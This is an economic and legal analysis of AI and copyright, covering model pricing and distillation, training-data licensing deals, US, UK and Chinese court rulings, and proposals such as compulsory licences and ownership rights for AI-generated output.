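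Votes on single answers probably understate how much models differ on long tasks, where small gaps in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes a 50-step job without an error 61 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time does so 22 per cent of the time. This may explain how Anthropic could raise its revenue twelvefold in a year while leading the votes by only a few points. Still, a customer whose software allows it can change models in an afternoon, and OpenAI's price cuts suggest that the company takes this risk seriously.

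Large customers can also press for discounts by asking several model owners for quotes, while individual subscribers pay the listed price. Sacra calculates that the roughly 11,900 customers who each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September contributed 74 per cent of its revenue. They paid an average of $2.2 million each, while about 40 million smaller customers paid roughly $230 each.

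Chip customers have far less choice. A company that wants to leave Nvidia has to adapt its software to other chips and then wait until a supplier has stock. Alternatives are growing. The total computing power of shipments of Google's chips, which it designs with Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But those chips need the same fast memory as Nvidia's, so new chip designers don't increase the memory supply.

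### How much of this comes from copyright

Copyright has almost nothing to do with the shortage of chips or the price of memory. If the law protected every generated picture, the memory maker SK Hynix would still have about as many orders and the same factories. Better algorithms and hardware, rather than copyright law, also explain much of the fall in the price of using a model that reaches a given test score. Anthropic and OpenAI have high revenue because they have good models, large sales forces and the money to rent computing, and both have grown several-fold in a year despite the lack of copyright in output.

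The legal rule matters most for distillation, but it is hard to say how much, because competitors also catch up by reading published research, hiring one another's staff and buying more chips. Suppose cheap rivals forced all of the $600 million in price cuts and discounts at Anthropic, and a third of their strength came from distilling other companies' models. If copyright could have stopped that completely, its absence cost Anthropic $200 million in the quarter, a little over 1 per cent of revenue. The figure leaves out customers who left for a rival, so the true cost could be several times higher, but it would still be small next to the $4.3 billion rise in the compute bill.

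China offers weak evidence that customer ownership of output is not enough to let model owners charge high prices. Courts there have protected some AI pictures, but Fortune describes the country's large model owners as fighting a brutal price war, and they earn a fraction of what the American leaders do. The evidence is weak because those rulings concern pictures made with detailed prompts and barely address whether a company may train on a rival's answers, so they could hardly have prevented the price war.

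The rule also costs model owners revenue when it lowers their customers' earnings. This loss is largest when many customers sell what they make with the model. It is small for Anthropic, because much of its business comes from companies that write code to run on their own servers. The rule affects compute holders even less directly. A distilled model runs on the same kinds of chips as the original, so if it is cheap enough to attract more users, compute holders may rent out more chips.

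## Bargaining between AI developers and owners of human-made work

Besides chips, model owners need text, pictures and recordings to train on, and people or companies own much of that material. The price they can charge depends on what each side would get without a deal.

Suppose a model owner could earn an extra $10 million by training on an archive of bird photographs. The archive expects that it would then lose $1 million in sales to generated pictures. The last column shows the prices that would leave both sides better off than they would be without a deal.

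| Training without permission is | Model owner without a deal | Archive without a deal | Possible price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Copies the photographs from the web for $200,000 | Loses $1 million in sales | $0 to $200,000 |
| Illegal, and easy to stop | Does without the photographs | Keeps its sales | $1 million to $10 million |
| Possibly illegal | Copies them and risks a lawsuit | Loses the sales and sues | $7 million to $9 million |

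The last row assumes a 40 per cent chance of $20 million in damages, or $8 million on average, and legal costs of $1 million for each side. The price can then be higher than under a clear ban, because US damages can depend on the number of works copied rather than on what they are worth to the copier.

Substitutes weaken an archive owner's bargaining position. A model owner that needs only one of two archives might value the first at $10 million and the second at $9 million. If the second would sell for $1 million, the model owner could gain $8 million by buying it, so it will pay at most $2 million for the first.

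The lack of copyright in AI output doesn't help the archive in any of these cases. Like the record labels, it can charge because it owns its works. If anything, the rule lowers the price of training material, because anyone can train on unowned AI pictures found online, a free substitute for some human-made ones. Customers also pay less for an AI model when they can't own what they generate, which leaves the developer less to spend on data, as in Yang and Zhang's model.

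The rule does help people who sell finished work to buyers who want exclusivity. If the coffee roaster values exclusive use of a heron picture at $200, it will pay up to $200 more for an illustrator's heron than for an equally good generated one. The cafés that want any nice croissant picture will pay nothing extra.

### Where the court cases stand

US judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They have issued conflicting rulings on AI training.

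| Case | Date of ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, California | June 2025 | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated books was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta, California | June 2025 | Fair use, because the authors offered too little evidence of harm |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London | November 2025 | Getty lost on copyright and won narrowly on trademarks |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, US appeals court | September 2026 | Not fair use |

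In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup ruled that the company could train on books it had bought, but he did not excuse its downloading of millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the second judge rejected objections that the payout was too small.

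Under the same damages rules as in the Suno case, Anthropic would have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion for these books. It settled for roughly four times the minimum. That was about a third of its expected revenue for 2025, but about eight days' revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

The settlement may do little to raise what AI developers pay for books in future. If a developer may train on any book it has bought, it can buy one copy and scan it instead of paying for a licence. At $20 a book, the same 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million. Authors would have far more bargaining power if higher courts disagreed with Alsup about training itself.

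Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the first US appeals decision on AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judgments. It hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with passages ranked from great to irrelevant, and the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. The district judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

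In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its headnotes for a very similar purpose. Thomson Reuters says it had refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*.

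Lawyers disagree about how widely the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* applies. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, treats the ruling as a warning to the makers of chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong to protect the headnotes and damaged fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) adds that headnotes involve little creativity and that Ross competed more directly with its source than chatbots do. So novelists have a stronger claim than Thomson Reuters on the nature of the work,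 but a weaker one on competition, because few people ask a chatbot for a book instead of buying a particular thriller.

Judges also disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. The district judge in the Ross case held that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). On that view, every licence a publisher sells helps other publishers show that such a market exists. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases rejected this reasoning as circular, because an owner can charge for a use only if the law already requires permission for it.

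In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The judge held that the model itself was not an infringing copy, because it does not store Getty's pictures, and Getty got permission to appeal that ruling. Getty won only on trademarks, over some generated images that included its watermark. If the ruling on the model stands, a developer can train abroad and offer the model in Britain without a licence, so British owners have little legal leverage against it there. Getty has also sued Stability AI in California.

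Dozens of other suits are pending in the United States, including the record labels' cases against Suno and Udio. On 5 November, Williams (2026) wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the courts had not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work.

### AI books and the evidence missing in Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided the Meta case, thought authors might win with a different argument, which he called market dilution. If training on novels lets people generate enough competing novels, sales of the originals could fall even if no generated book copies any of them. But the authors suing Meta had offered no real evidence of this.

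Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied the effect using 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers supplied the daily sales figures. The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram, an AI detector that labels each chapter passage by passage. They counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25 per cent of its passages. In tests on other texts, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of human writing and missed 0.14 per cent of AI writing.

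| Share of the total | Books with no AI text | Up to 25% AI text | More than 25% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Copies sold | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Revenue | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text sold worse than average, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The number of books that sold in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

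That fall overstates the damage. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the number in the sample would have grown 13-fold by the end, and older books usually sell less. A better measure is each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. This fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books with no AI text. Books with no AI text held about 88 per cent of places in the top 25 where AI books were rarest and 63 per cent where AI books were most common.

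The main exception was the fantasy, supernatural and horror group, where revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35 per cent. AI books arrived there latest and in the smallest numbers. Chakrabarty and his co-authors take this as a sign that the losses elsewhere were not part of a general slump, but they acknowledge that they measured associations, not causes. One genre group is also weak evidence, since fantasy may simply have become more popular.

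The study answers Chhabria's question about whether the two kinds of book compete, because they sell in the same rankings and none of these books disclosed whether it contained AI text. It does not establish that Meta's copying caused the losses. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels could write equally saleable romances, authors would lose the same sales without anyone infringing their copyright. Among the 50 best-selling books in each group, phrases found in only a few older books covered 45 per cent of the text of AI books and 38 per cent of the others. This suggests that AI books draw on existing novels, but it cannot show which ones the model learned from.

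The best-selling AI book earned $643,000 from about 80,000 copies, although its publisher may own little of the text.

### What developers pay for licences

Few developers publish what they pay, so the table's figures come from press reports, except for the Anthropic settlement. That settlement pays for past copying and does not license future use.

| Developer and owner | Year agreed | Price |
|---|---|---|
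| Google and Reddit | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp | 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits |
| An AI company and HarperCollins | 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, which author and publisher split equally |
| Amazon and The New York Times | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Anthropic and book owners | 2025 | About $3,000 a book |

AI developers' deals with publishers of news and discussion cover more than permission to train. Reddit's users write new posts every minute, and Reddit can block a developer's software from collecting them. A newspaper can also sell the right to show today's article in a chatbot's answer. Like model owners, these companies can charge because they control access, and that control lasts even if courts decide that training is legal. A novelist has less control over access because anyone can buy the book.

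Individual creators receive small payments from these deals, if any. The HarperCollins deal pays an author $2,500 for three years. Google pays Reddit, not the users who wrote the posts. Stock libraries also usually pay contributors small amounts for training use.

### Why a single buyer underpays

Full copyright protection against training would not guarantee good prices either. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models one AI firm that buys work from many creators. The firm announces what it will pay each creator per unit of effort, the creators decide how hard to work, and the firm trains on the results. The firm earns more when its AI gives more accurate answers. Creators in this setup earn income only by selling to the firm, so they make no effort if the law lets it take their work for nothing.

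An AI developer that has to pay for human-made work still pays too little. Suppose every photograph by an unusual photographer is worth $100 to the developer. Her first photograph costs her $1 to take, the second $2, and so on, so 100 of them are worth taking. If the developer offers $50 each, she takes 50 and it keeps $2,500. If it offers $60 each, she takes 60 and it keeps only $2,400. No other price leaves it with more than $2,500, so it offers $50 and she takes half as many photographs as she should.

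A firm with no competition reduces the supply of original work more than the supply of work that resembles everyone else's. When many people photograph the same sunset, each extra picture adds little, so each photographer would supply little even in the ideal market. In a large market of similar creators, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the square of the amount already supplied. A firm with no competition behaves as if the work cost twice as much, which reduces the supply by a factor of the cube root of two, or about 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the unusual photographer. Dai and colleagues call this difference an originality penalty. The penalty concerns how far effort falls short of the ideal, so the original photographer may still earn more per picture than the others.

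A second version of the model follows the market over time and assumes that the firm considers only its immediate profit. As the AI model improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. The firm pays everybody the same price because it can't easily verify who is original, and that price falls until original creators leave. The AI model then stops improving, however much ordinary material the firm buys.

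The predicted underpayment depends on there being a single buyer. Several developers buy training material, and a publisher can sell the same archive to each of them, so large owners probably do better than the model predicts. Most creators also earn money from readers and viewers, so they wouldn't stop work if AI firms paid nothing. But the prediction may fit small sellers, who have to accept whatever terms a large buyer offers.

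To counter the buyer's power, Dai and colleagues propose an organisation that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to what their work adds, somewhat as ASCAP and BMI do for songwriters. It could threaten to withdraw everyone's work, which no single illustrator can do. They assume that the organisation knows what each work adds and acts in its members' interest. ASCAP can at least count plays, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one photograph improved an AI model.

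### When the buyer also sells the work

A stock library that trains an image generator on its contributors' pictures both buys from them and competes with them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models such a platform with two artists, one better than the other, and customers whose tastes lie between their styles. The platform sets one price for the artists' pictures and another for AI pictures, which can match any taste. If an artist leaves, the platform loses her pictures as training data.

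The example below applies their formulas to 1,000 customers. A work that perfectly matches a customer's taste is worth $8 if it comes from the better artist, $6 if it comes from the weaker one and $7 if it comes from the AI. Artists get 30 per cent of sales, and the weaker artist leaves if she earns less than $150.

| | Before AI | With AI, no pay for training | With AI, pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
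| Price of an artist's picture | $3.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | None sold | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Better artist's sales | 450 | 300 | 50 |
| Weaker artist's sales | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| AI pictures sold | 0 | 600 | 950 |
| Better artist's income | $473 | $450 | $1,110 |
| Weaker artist's income | $263 | $150 | $998 |
| Platform's income | $1,715 | $5,600 | $4,918 |
| Customers' gain | $1,325 | $500 | $13 |

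If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep the weaker artist selling or lose her data. It therefore holds the price of artists' pictures at $5, where her 100 sales bring in exactly $150. If it has to share the AI revenue, she gets almost $1,000 without selling a picture, and the platform can raise the price and move customers to AI. Both artists earn more at the customers' expense, because the platform charges customers nearly everything the pictures are worth to them.

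This result holds only if each artist is hard to replace. Goldberg and Lam's stock library had 62,000 sellers, and losing one would not make its generator worse. The platform would then have no reason to protect her sales even if it did not pay her, so payment for training would raise her income without reducing her sales. The result is more plausible for a platform that depends on a few well-known artists, or for artists who can leave as a group.

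### A compulsory licence

Under a compulsory licence, any developer may train on any work without asking, but must pay a royalty set by a public authority. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, concludes that such a licence is usually the best of four options for society as a whole.

| Option, from best to worst | Work available for training | Money for new work |
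|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | Nearly all | Yes |
| Developers must ask each owner | Only what they can clear | Yes |
| Training is free | Nearly all | None |
| Training is free unless the owner objects | Less, since some owners object | None |

Peukert argues that paying for a novel that already exists doesn't create more training data, but the prospect of payment may persuade its author to write another. Uploads to the photo site Unsplash fell by about 20 per cent after it released pictures for commercial AI training. Individual deals could also pay for new work, but finding and negotiating with millions of owners costs too much, and developers would end up with whatever the largest owners sell. Peukert wants a royalty just high enough to keep new work coming, because anything more only raises prices.

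The royalty in his model is a percentage of the AI firm's revenue, and he argues that consumers would pay most of it. According to his formulas, the consumers' share depends on competition. If the AI firm charges the monopoly price, a 10 per cent royalty raises the price by about 5 per cent and consumers bear a third of the loss. If competition has brought the price down to a fifth of that level, the royalty raises it by almost 10 per cent and consumers bear about four-fifths of the loss. These figures leave out any gain from better training data. The second case is probably more realistic, since model owners compete closely.

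The main objection is that owners would lose the right to refuse a deal. Thomson Reuters could not have kept its headnotes from a competitor, and The New York Times could not have held out for $20 million a year. Owners' income would depend on an authority that has to guess the right rate. Peukert says the facts it would need are missing, including how much fresh data adds to a model's value and how the cost of creating new work rises. Large companies on both sides would also lobby the authority.

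The royalty would also have to be shared among many people. A rate of 1 per cent on the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, at this summer's rates, would raise about $1 billion a year. American publishers and authors registered 4.17 million new titles in 2025, so that would be about $250 a title even if journalists, musicians, photographers and programmers got nothing. Uncopyrightable books should get none of the money, but sellers rarely disclose AI text, so the authority would face false claims, as streaming services do with AI tracks.

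### Who the present rules favour

In the United States, the present rules favour developers over most individual creators. Developers have already trained on the work, and an author who wants payment has to sue or join a class action. Anthropic settled mainly because it had used pirate sites, and it paid only for books with a registered US copyright. British owners are in an even weaker position as long as developers can train elsewhere. Large owners do better, especially those that can keep developers from collecting new material they need, as Reddit does, or that own thousands of registered works, as the record labels do. Uncertainty about fair use also helps these owners, since they can threaten damages that no developer wants to risk.

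Large developers can also bear the costs better than small ones. Ross closed in 2021, five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and kept growing. But owners prefer to sue companies that can pay, and a small developer may escape notice if it doesn't compete directly with a large publisher.

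The form of payment also affects competition between developers. Suppose a developer needs $100 million of licences a year to build a good model. That is a quarter of 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, but five times the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. If court rulings made such licences necessary, they would keep small competitors out, and OpenAI and Anthropic might gain more from the reduced competition than they paid in fees. A royalty of 1 per cent of revenue would cost OpenAI $400 million and the start-up $200,000, so small developers have good reason to prefer a compulsory licence with such a royalty to the fixed fees in today's deals.

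## Who would gain if AI outputs could be owned

Record labels and publishers can charge AI developers for using their works because they own them. If lawmakers created similar rights over AI output, the coffee roaster's generated heron could belong to the designer who prompted it or to the company whose model produced it. They could also create a weaker right that lasts a few years and covers only close copies.

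| | The user owns it | The model owner owns it | A short right against close copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Users whose output becomes popular, and a model owner with few rivals | Model owners whose models beat the next best | Users, in the first few years |
| Who pays | People who would have copied for free | Users, and then their customers | People who want an exact copy early |
| Effect on concentration | Favours firms with large catalogues | Could shield the leading model owners from rivals | Small, unless firms can claim output in bulk |

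### Ownership by the user

Suppose a designer generates a flower pattern that becomes popular with stationery firms. If she owns the pattern, she collects $400 in licence fees in the first year, with the fees halving each year after that, for $800 in all. Nearly all of this comes from firms that would otherwise copy the pattern. Without ownership, she might collect one $50 fee before the copying starts.

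The fees depend on firms wanting that particular pattern. A firm that likes another pattern just as well can generate it for $3. Ownership would therefore earn money only for the few users whose output catches on. Most AI-generated tracks on Tidal go unplayed, so a copyright would earn their makers nothing.

The model owner also gains from this rule if it has few rivals, as in the earlier single-seller example.

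### Ownership by the model owner

If a company owned its model's outputs, it could charge users a share of what they earn from them. Suppose a busy designer earns $1,500 a month with the best image model and $1,440 with the next best, while each of 20 part-time designers earns $150 or $144. The busy designer would pay up to $60 a month extra for the better model, and the others up to $6 each. A flat surcharge of $6 brings in $126, and one of $60 brings in only $60 because the part-time designers won't pay it. A royalty of 4 per cent brings in $180, made up of $60 from the busy designer and $6 from each of the others. At any higher rate, the designers would switch to the other model.

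The model owner could already ask for that royalty in a contract, and Midjourney similarly requires large companies to buy a more expensive plan. Ownership would also let the model owner sue people who have no contract with it, such as the rival roaster that copies the heron. But Midjourney would have little reason to sue over a coffee bag, and a roaster that wants to be able to sue would prefer a model owner that gives it the copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic already assign their users any rights they have in the outputs. So for paying customers, the result would probably be close to user ownership.

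Zhang, Fan and Guo (2025) warn in *Digital Alchemy* that ownership could also make developers liable when a user deliberately generates something that infringes copyright.

The leading developers might still want one part of the copyright, the right to train other models on the answers. A model owner could keep that right and give its users the rest. The roaster wouldn't care, but a developer that collected answers from the web could then be infringing copyright even if it had never accepted the terms of service. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, keeping a six-month lead instead of a four-month one was worth $600 million. If courts decided that such training was not fair use, this rule would increase concentration among model owners more than either of the others.

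### A short, weak right

According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some respondents to a government consultation wanted to limit protection for AI output to between two and ten years, to match the small effort involved. The shorter term would make little difference for the flower pattern. The designer would earn $600 of the $800 under a two-year right, and all but 78 cents under a ten-year right. A song that earned a steady $100 a year would lose much more, since it would earn $200 in two years instead of $5,000 in fifty.

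Limiting the right so that it covers only close copies would weaken it more. The rival roaster couldn't print the same heron, but it could generate a similar one for a few cents.

A short right could also make people more honest about using AI. In the volume Lutes edited, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel point out that the US system relies on applicants to disclose AI use, and that they will do so only if the likely penalty for hiding it is large enough. Suppose full copyright in the pattern is worth $200 to the designer, and hiding her AI use carries a 3 per cent chance of losing $2,500, or $75 on average. If AI output gets no protection, she gains $125 on average by hiding it. If she can get a two-year right worth $150 by disclosing it, hiding it gains her only another $50, which is less than the $75 she would lose on average.

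Ukraine has had a special right for AI output since January 2023. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) explains that the right lasts 25 years, arises automatically and includes the same economic rights as copyright. The law names both the software's authors and its lawful users as possible owners without choosing between them, so a designer and a model owner could both claim the same AI-generated heron.

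The Ukrainian right is valid only if the works used to generate the output were used lawfully. The IPKat reads this condition as covering training data. A designer who uses Midjourney can hardly prove how the company trained its model. If courts enforced the condition, a picture from a model trained on licensed work would be worth more than the same picture from another model. Stock libraries that train generators on their own contributors' pictures would gain, and other developers would have more reason to pay rights holders.

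Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, found no case that had applied Ukraine's right, and considers its long term and full set of rights excessive. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, opposes any new right of this kind in the European Union. Its *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* argues that nobody has shown a need for one, and that people would still have to work out which kind of protection each picture had.

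### China

Chinese courts apply ordinary copyright to AI pictures when the user can show enough creative input. In the 2023 Beijing case, a user named Li had generated a realistic picture of a young woman, and a blogger reused it without permission. The court ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan in damages, or about $70, according to The Decoder's *Beijing internet court grants copyright to AI-generated image*. That would cover less than an hour of a lawyer's time at $100 an hour. The judge later said she had considered the effect on "emerging industries" (*Beijing court rules AI-generated content covered by copyright, eschews US stand* (2023)).

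The 2025 Changshu case brought a larger award of 10,000 yuan, but the court interpreted the right narrowly. The picture showed half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape. Two companies posted close copies online and built a real floating half-heart at a property development. Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) reports that the copyright covered only the picture. The companies owed nothing for the installation, which was probably worth more to them than the posts. The court ruled for the user partly because Midjourney's user agreement gives users the rights in their output, a term that does almost nothing for American users.

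A court in Wuhan also sided with the maker of an AI picture that a company had used to advertise AI painting courses (Liu and Chen, 2025, *Wuhan court backs netizen in AI art dispute*).

*A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) covers a failed copyright claim in Zhangjiagang. The claimant had used Midjourney to design butterfly-shaped children's chairs and posted the pictures with her prompt. When a seller brought out a similar chair, she demanded 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). The judge asked her to make the pictures again, but the same prompt produced completely different chairs, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*.

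In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced a decision, upheld on appeal, that puts the burden of proof on the person claiming copyright in an AI-generated picture. The claimant must explain their creative thinking, their prompts, and how they chose and changed the picture, and must supply evidence (National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025)). Recreating the picture afterwards is not enough, according to Linklaters' *China documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright*.

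Under the proof requirement, ownership depends on record-keeping. An agency can routinely save every prompt and draft, while a freelancer who deletes old files may lose ownership rights. An image service that keeps its users' full history could charge for this or use it to discourage them from leaving.

Ma (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, cautions that the early decisions in favour of users came from first-level courts and may not reflect wider practice.

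### Britain

Since 1988, British law has protected "computer-generated" text, pictures and music, meaning works with no human author. The protection lasts 50 years, and the owner is whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work. The UK Government thinks this will usually be the person who typed the prompt. In principle, then, a British designer who prompts an AI for a picture of a heron owns the picture, while an American designer doesn't.

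The British protection is less secure than it looks because a protected work has to be original. Courts now take that to mean it expresses its author's personal choices, which is hard to reconcile with a work that has no human author. Courts have hardly tested the rule, so a buyer would be unwise to pay much extra for the protection.

The government proposed in March 2026 to remove this protection and keep copyright for work that people make with AI's help. Of those who answered the consultation's online questions on the subject, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection, though many of them came from the creative industries. The government found little evidence that anyone used it or that it had much economic effect. It set no timetable for repeal, so the rule remains in force for now (Stephenson Harwood, *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright*). In October the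 chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

OpenAI told the government that removing the protection wouldn't affect the company because it claims no copyright in output. That doesn't account for customers who sell their output, whose demand for OpenAI's systems could fall if they lost the protection. Some respondents warned that AI systems would become less attractive, but they offered little evidence.

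Repeal would leave AI-generated music partly protected. British law gives the producer of a sound recording a separate right that requires no human creativity, so it covers AI-generated recordings as well as recordings of birdsong.

### Whether AI-made works need an incentive

ICLE's *UK Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025), a submission by a law and economics research centre, criticised the government for concentrating on training data and neglecting the market for AI output. It argued that this market could give creators new ways to earn money, that exclusive rights would help them do so, and that demand for AI tools would rise with their earnings.

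Bruegel's *Why should EU copyright protection be reduced to realise the innovation benefits* takes the opposite view. It argues that a machine can now produce a new work for about the cost of copying an old one, so nobody has a reason to pirate the old one and copyright is unnecessary. This is convincing for a generic picture of a croissant, but not for the heron on a well-known coffee bag, which a rival may copy because shoppers recognise it.

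The economists' volume edited by Lutes sets a stricter test. Even if AI works were worth more to society than the human works they displaced, protection would make sense only if the extra works it led to were worth more than the access people lost.

The best candidates for protection are works that cost a lot to make but have no human author. Suppose a firm generates 100,000 tunes at 5 cents each, pays $1 per tune to play them to test listeners, and lets software choose the one that most people finish. The firm has spent $105,000 to get one tune, nearly all of it on testing. A rival can copy that tune without paying for the 99,999 failures. Since creators often can't predict what will succeed, such testing can be valuable.

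But the firm has options even if it can't copyright the AI's tunes. It could upload them to streaming services to test them on real listeners, and services such as Spotify would pay for the plays. It could also pay a musician $1,000 to rework the winning tune, which might earn the new version a copyright. If a cheap human contribution is enough to secure copyright, few expensive works will lack it.

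Protection for AI output could also hurt human authors by attracting more AI works to compete with theirs. Reimers and Waldfogel worry about lost variety. New musical genres often begin when many musicians try slightly different things and one of these experiments catches on, and nobody knows whether AI can do this. But they also say AI might help people carry out unusual ideas more cheaply.

Music offers a precedent for creators losing income while their costs fall. After file sharing began, revenue from recorded music fell by half, but musicians did not produce less new music, probably because recording and distributing it had become much cheaper. The precedent is weaker for illustrators because musicians still had their copyrights and could sell concert tickets.

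### Ten million logos

Automatic ownership could also reward firms that generate works only to make claims against other people. Suppose a firm generates ten million logos at a cent each, for $100,000, in a country where the user owns them. It publishes them all and uses software to compare them with the logos of new businesses. One in a thousand closely resembles a logo in use, so the firm sends 10,000 letters, which cost it $5 each, demanding $300 from each business, less than many lawyers would charge to reply.

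| Share of businesses that pay | Fees collected | Result after the $150,000 outlay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1,800,000 | $1,650,000 profit |
| 5% | $150,000 | Breaks even |
| 1% | $30,000 | $120,000 loss |

Most of these businesses would legally owe nothing. Copyright forbids copying, so someone who comes up with the same logo without copying it does not infringe, a defence known as independent creation. According to the volume edited by Lutes, a claimant in the United States usually has to show that the other side had an opportunity to see and copy the work, and then the other side usually has to show that it didn't copy. A baker who drew her own logo could produce the sketches. A bakery that was using its logo before the firm generated the similar one couldn't have copied it.

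A bakery that got its logo from an image model would have more trouble. The baker has no way of knowing whether the model trained on the firm's published logos. In his chapter of the volume, the economist Joshua Gans warns that it may be extremely hard to prove a model trained on the open web never saw a particular work. The baker could show that the model hadn't seen the firm's logos if it finished training before they were published, but would need the model owner to confirm the dates. Gans wants evidence on how often independent creation succeeds as a defence, because AI users lose little if it rarely works anyway.

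Even with a sound defence, the baker may pay $300 to avoid the trouble. But the firm would lose money suing each bakery over $300, and fewer businesses will pay once they realise that it never sues.

The firm would do better to sue one defendant with many matching logos because, as the economists observe, pursuing a few large infringers costs less per infringement than pursuing many small ones. If all 10,000 businesses had bought their logos from the same AI logo service, the firm could bring a single case. At $70 per logo, the amount Li won for his picture, that case would be worth $700,000. A large service could pay lawyers to fight it and filter out logos that match published ones, while a small service might have to settle or close.

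The Beijing court's demand for proof of creative effort would largely stop this business. If a person spent just one minute on each logo, ten million logos would take almost 167,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that labor would cost $3.3 million, more than the $3 million the firm would collect if every business paid.

A registration fee would have a similar effect. COMMUNIA proposes full copyright only for works that their authors have registered, whether or not they used AI. At $1 per work, the firm would have to pay $10 million before sending a letter, while the designer would pay $1 for her flower pattern.

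### Effects on the market so far

Nobody seems to have measured how owning AI output affects prices, earnings or market shares in any country that allows it. The UK Government asked for such evidence and received mostly guesses. One creative technology respondent suggested that games and publishing could lose licensing income if AI made 20 to 30 per cent of their output, but the government noted that the estimate might include work with enough human input to keep its copyright. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukraine still had no landmark rulings on AI and copyright. The Chinese rulings show what courts award after someone copies a picture, but they are little evidence of what clients pay for one.

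Investment figures, sometimes used to argue that protecting AI outputs is unnecessary, are good evidence that companies will build models without such protection. Shtefan notes that generative AI attracted $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, although most countries did not protect its output. The UK Government adds that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain, though neither has a special rule for computer-generated works. These figures are much weaker evidence of whether anyone would spend more on making songs or pictures with those models if the results could be owned.

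The closest thing to a measurement is still the 32 per cent fall in freelance AI art prices after the first Thaler ruling, which may have had other causes. Music could provide a cleaner comparison, because Britain protects AI-generated recordings and the United States doesn't. Streaming income would probably differ little, since the services decide for themselves whether to pay for AI tracks. The fees that film-makers and advertisers pay for recordings are more likely to differ, because in Britain the owner of a recording can refuse them permission to use it.
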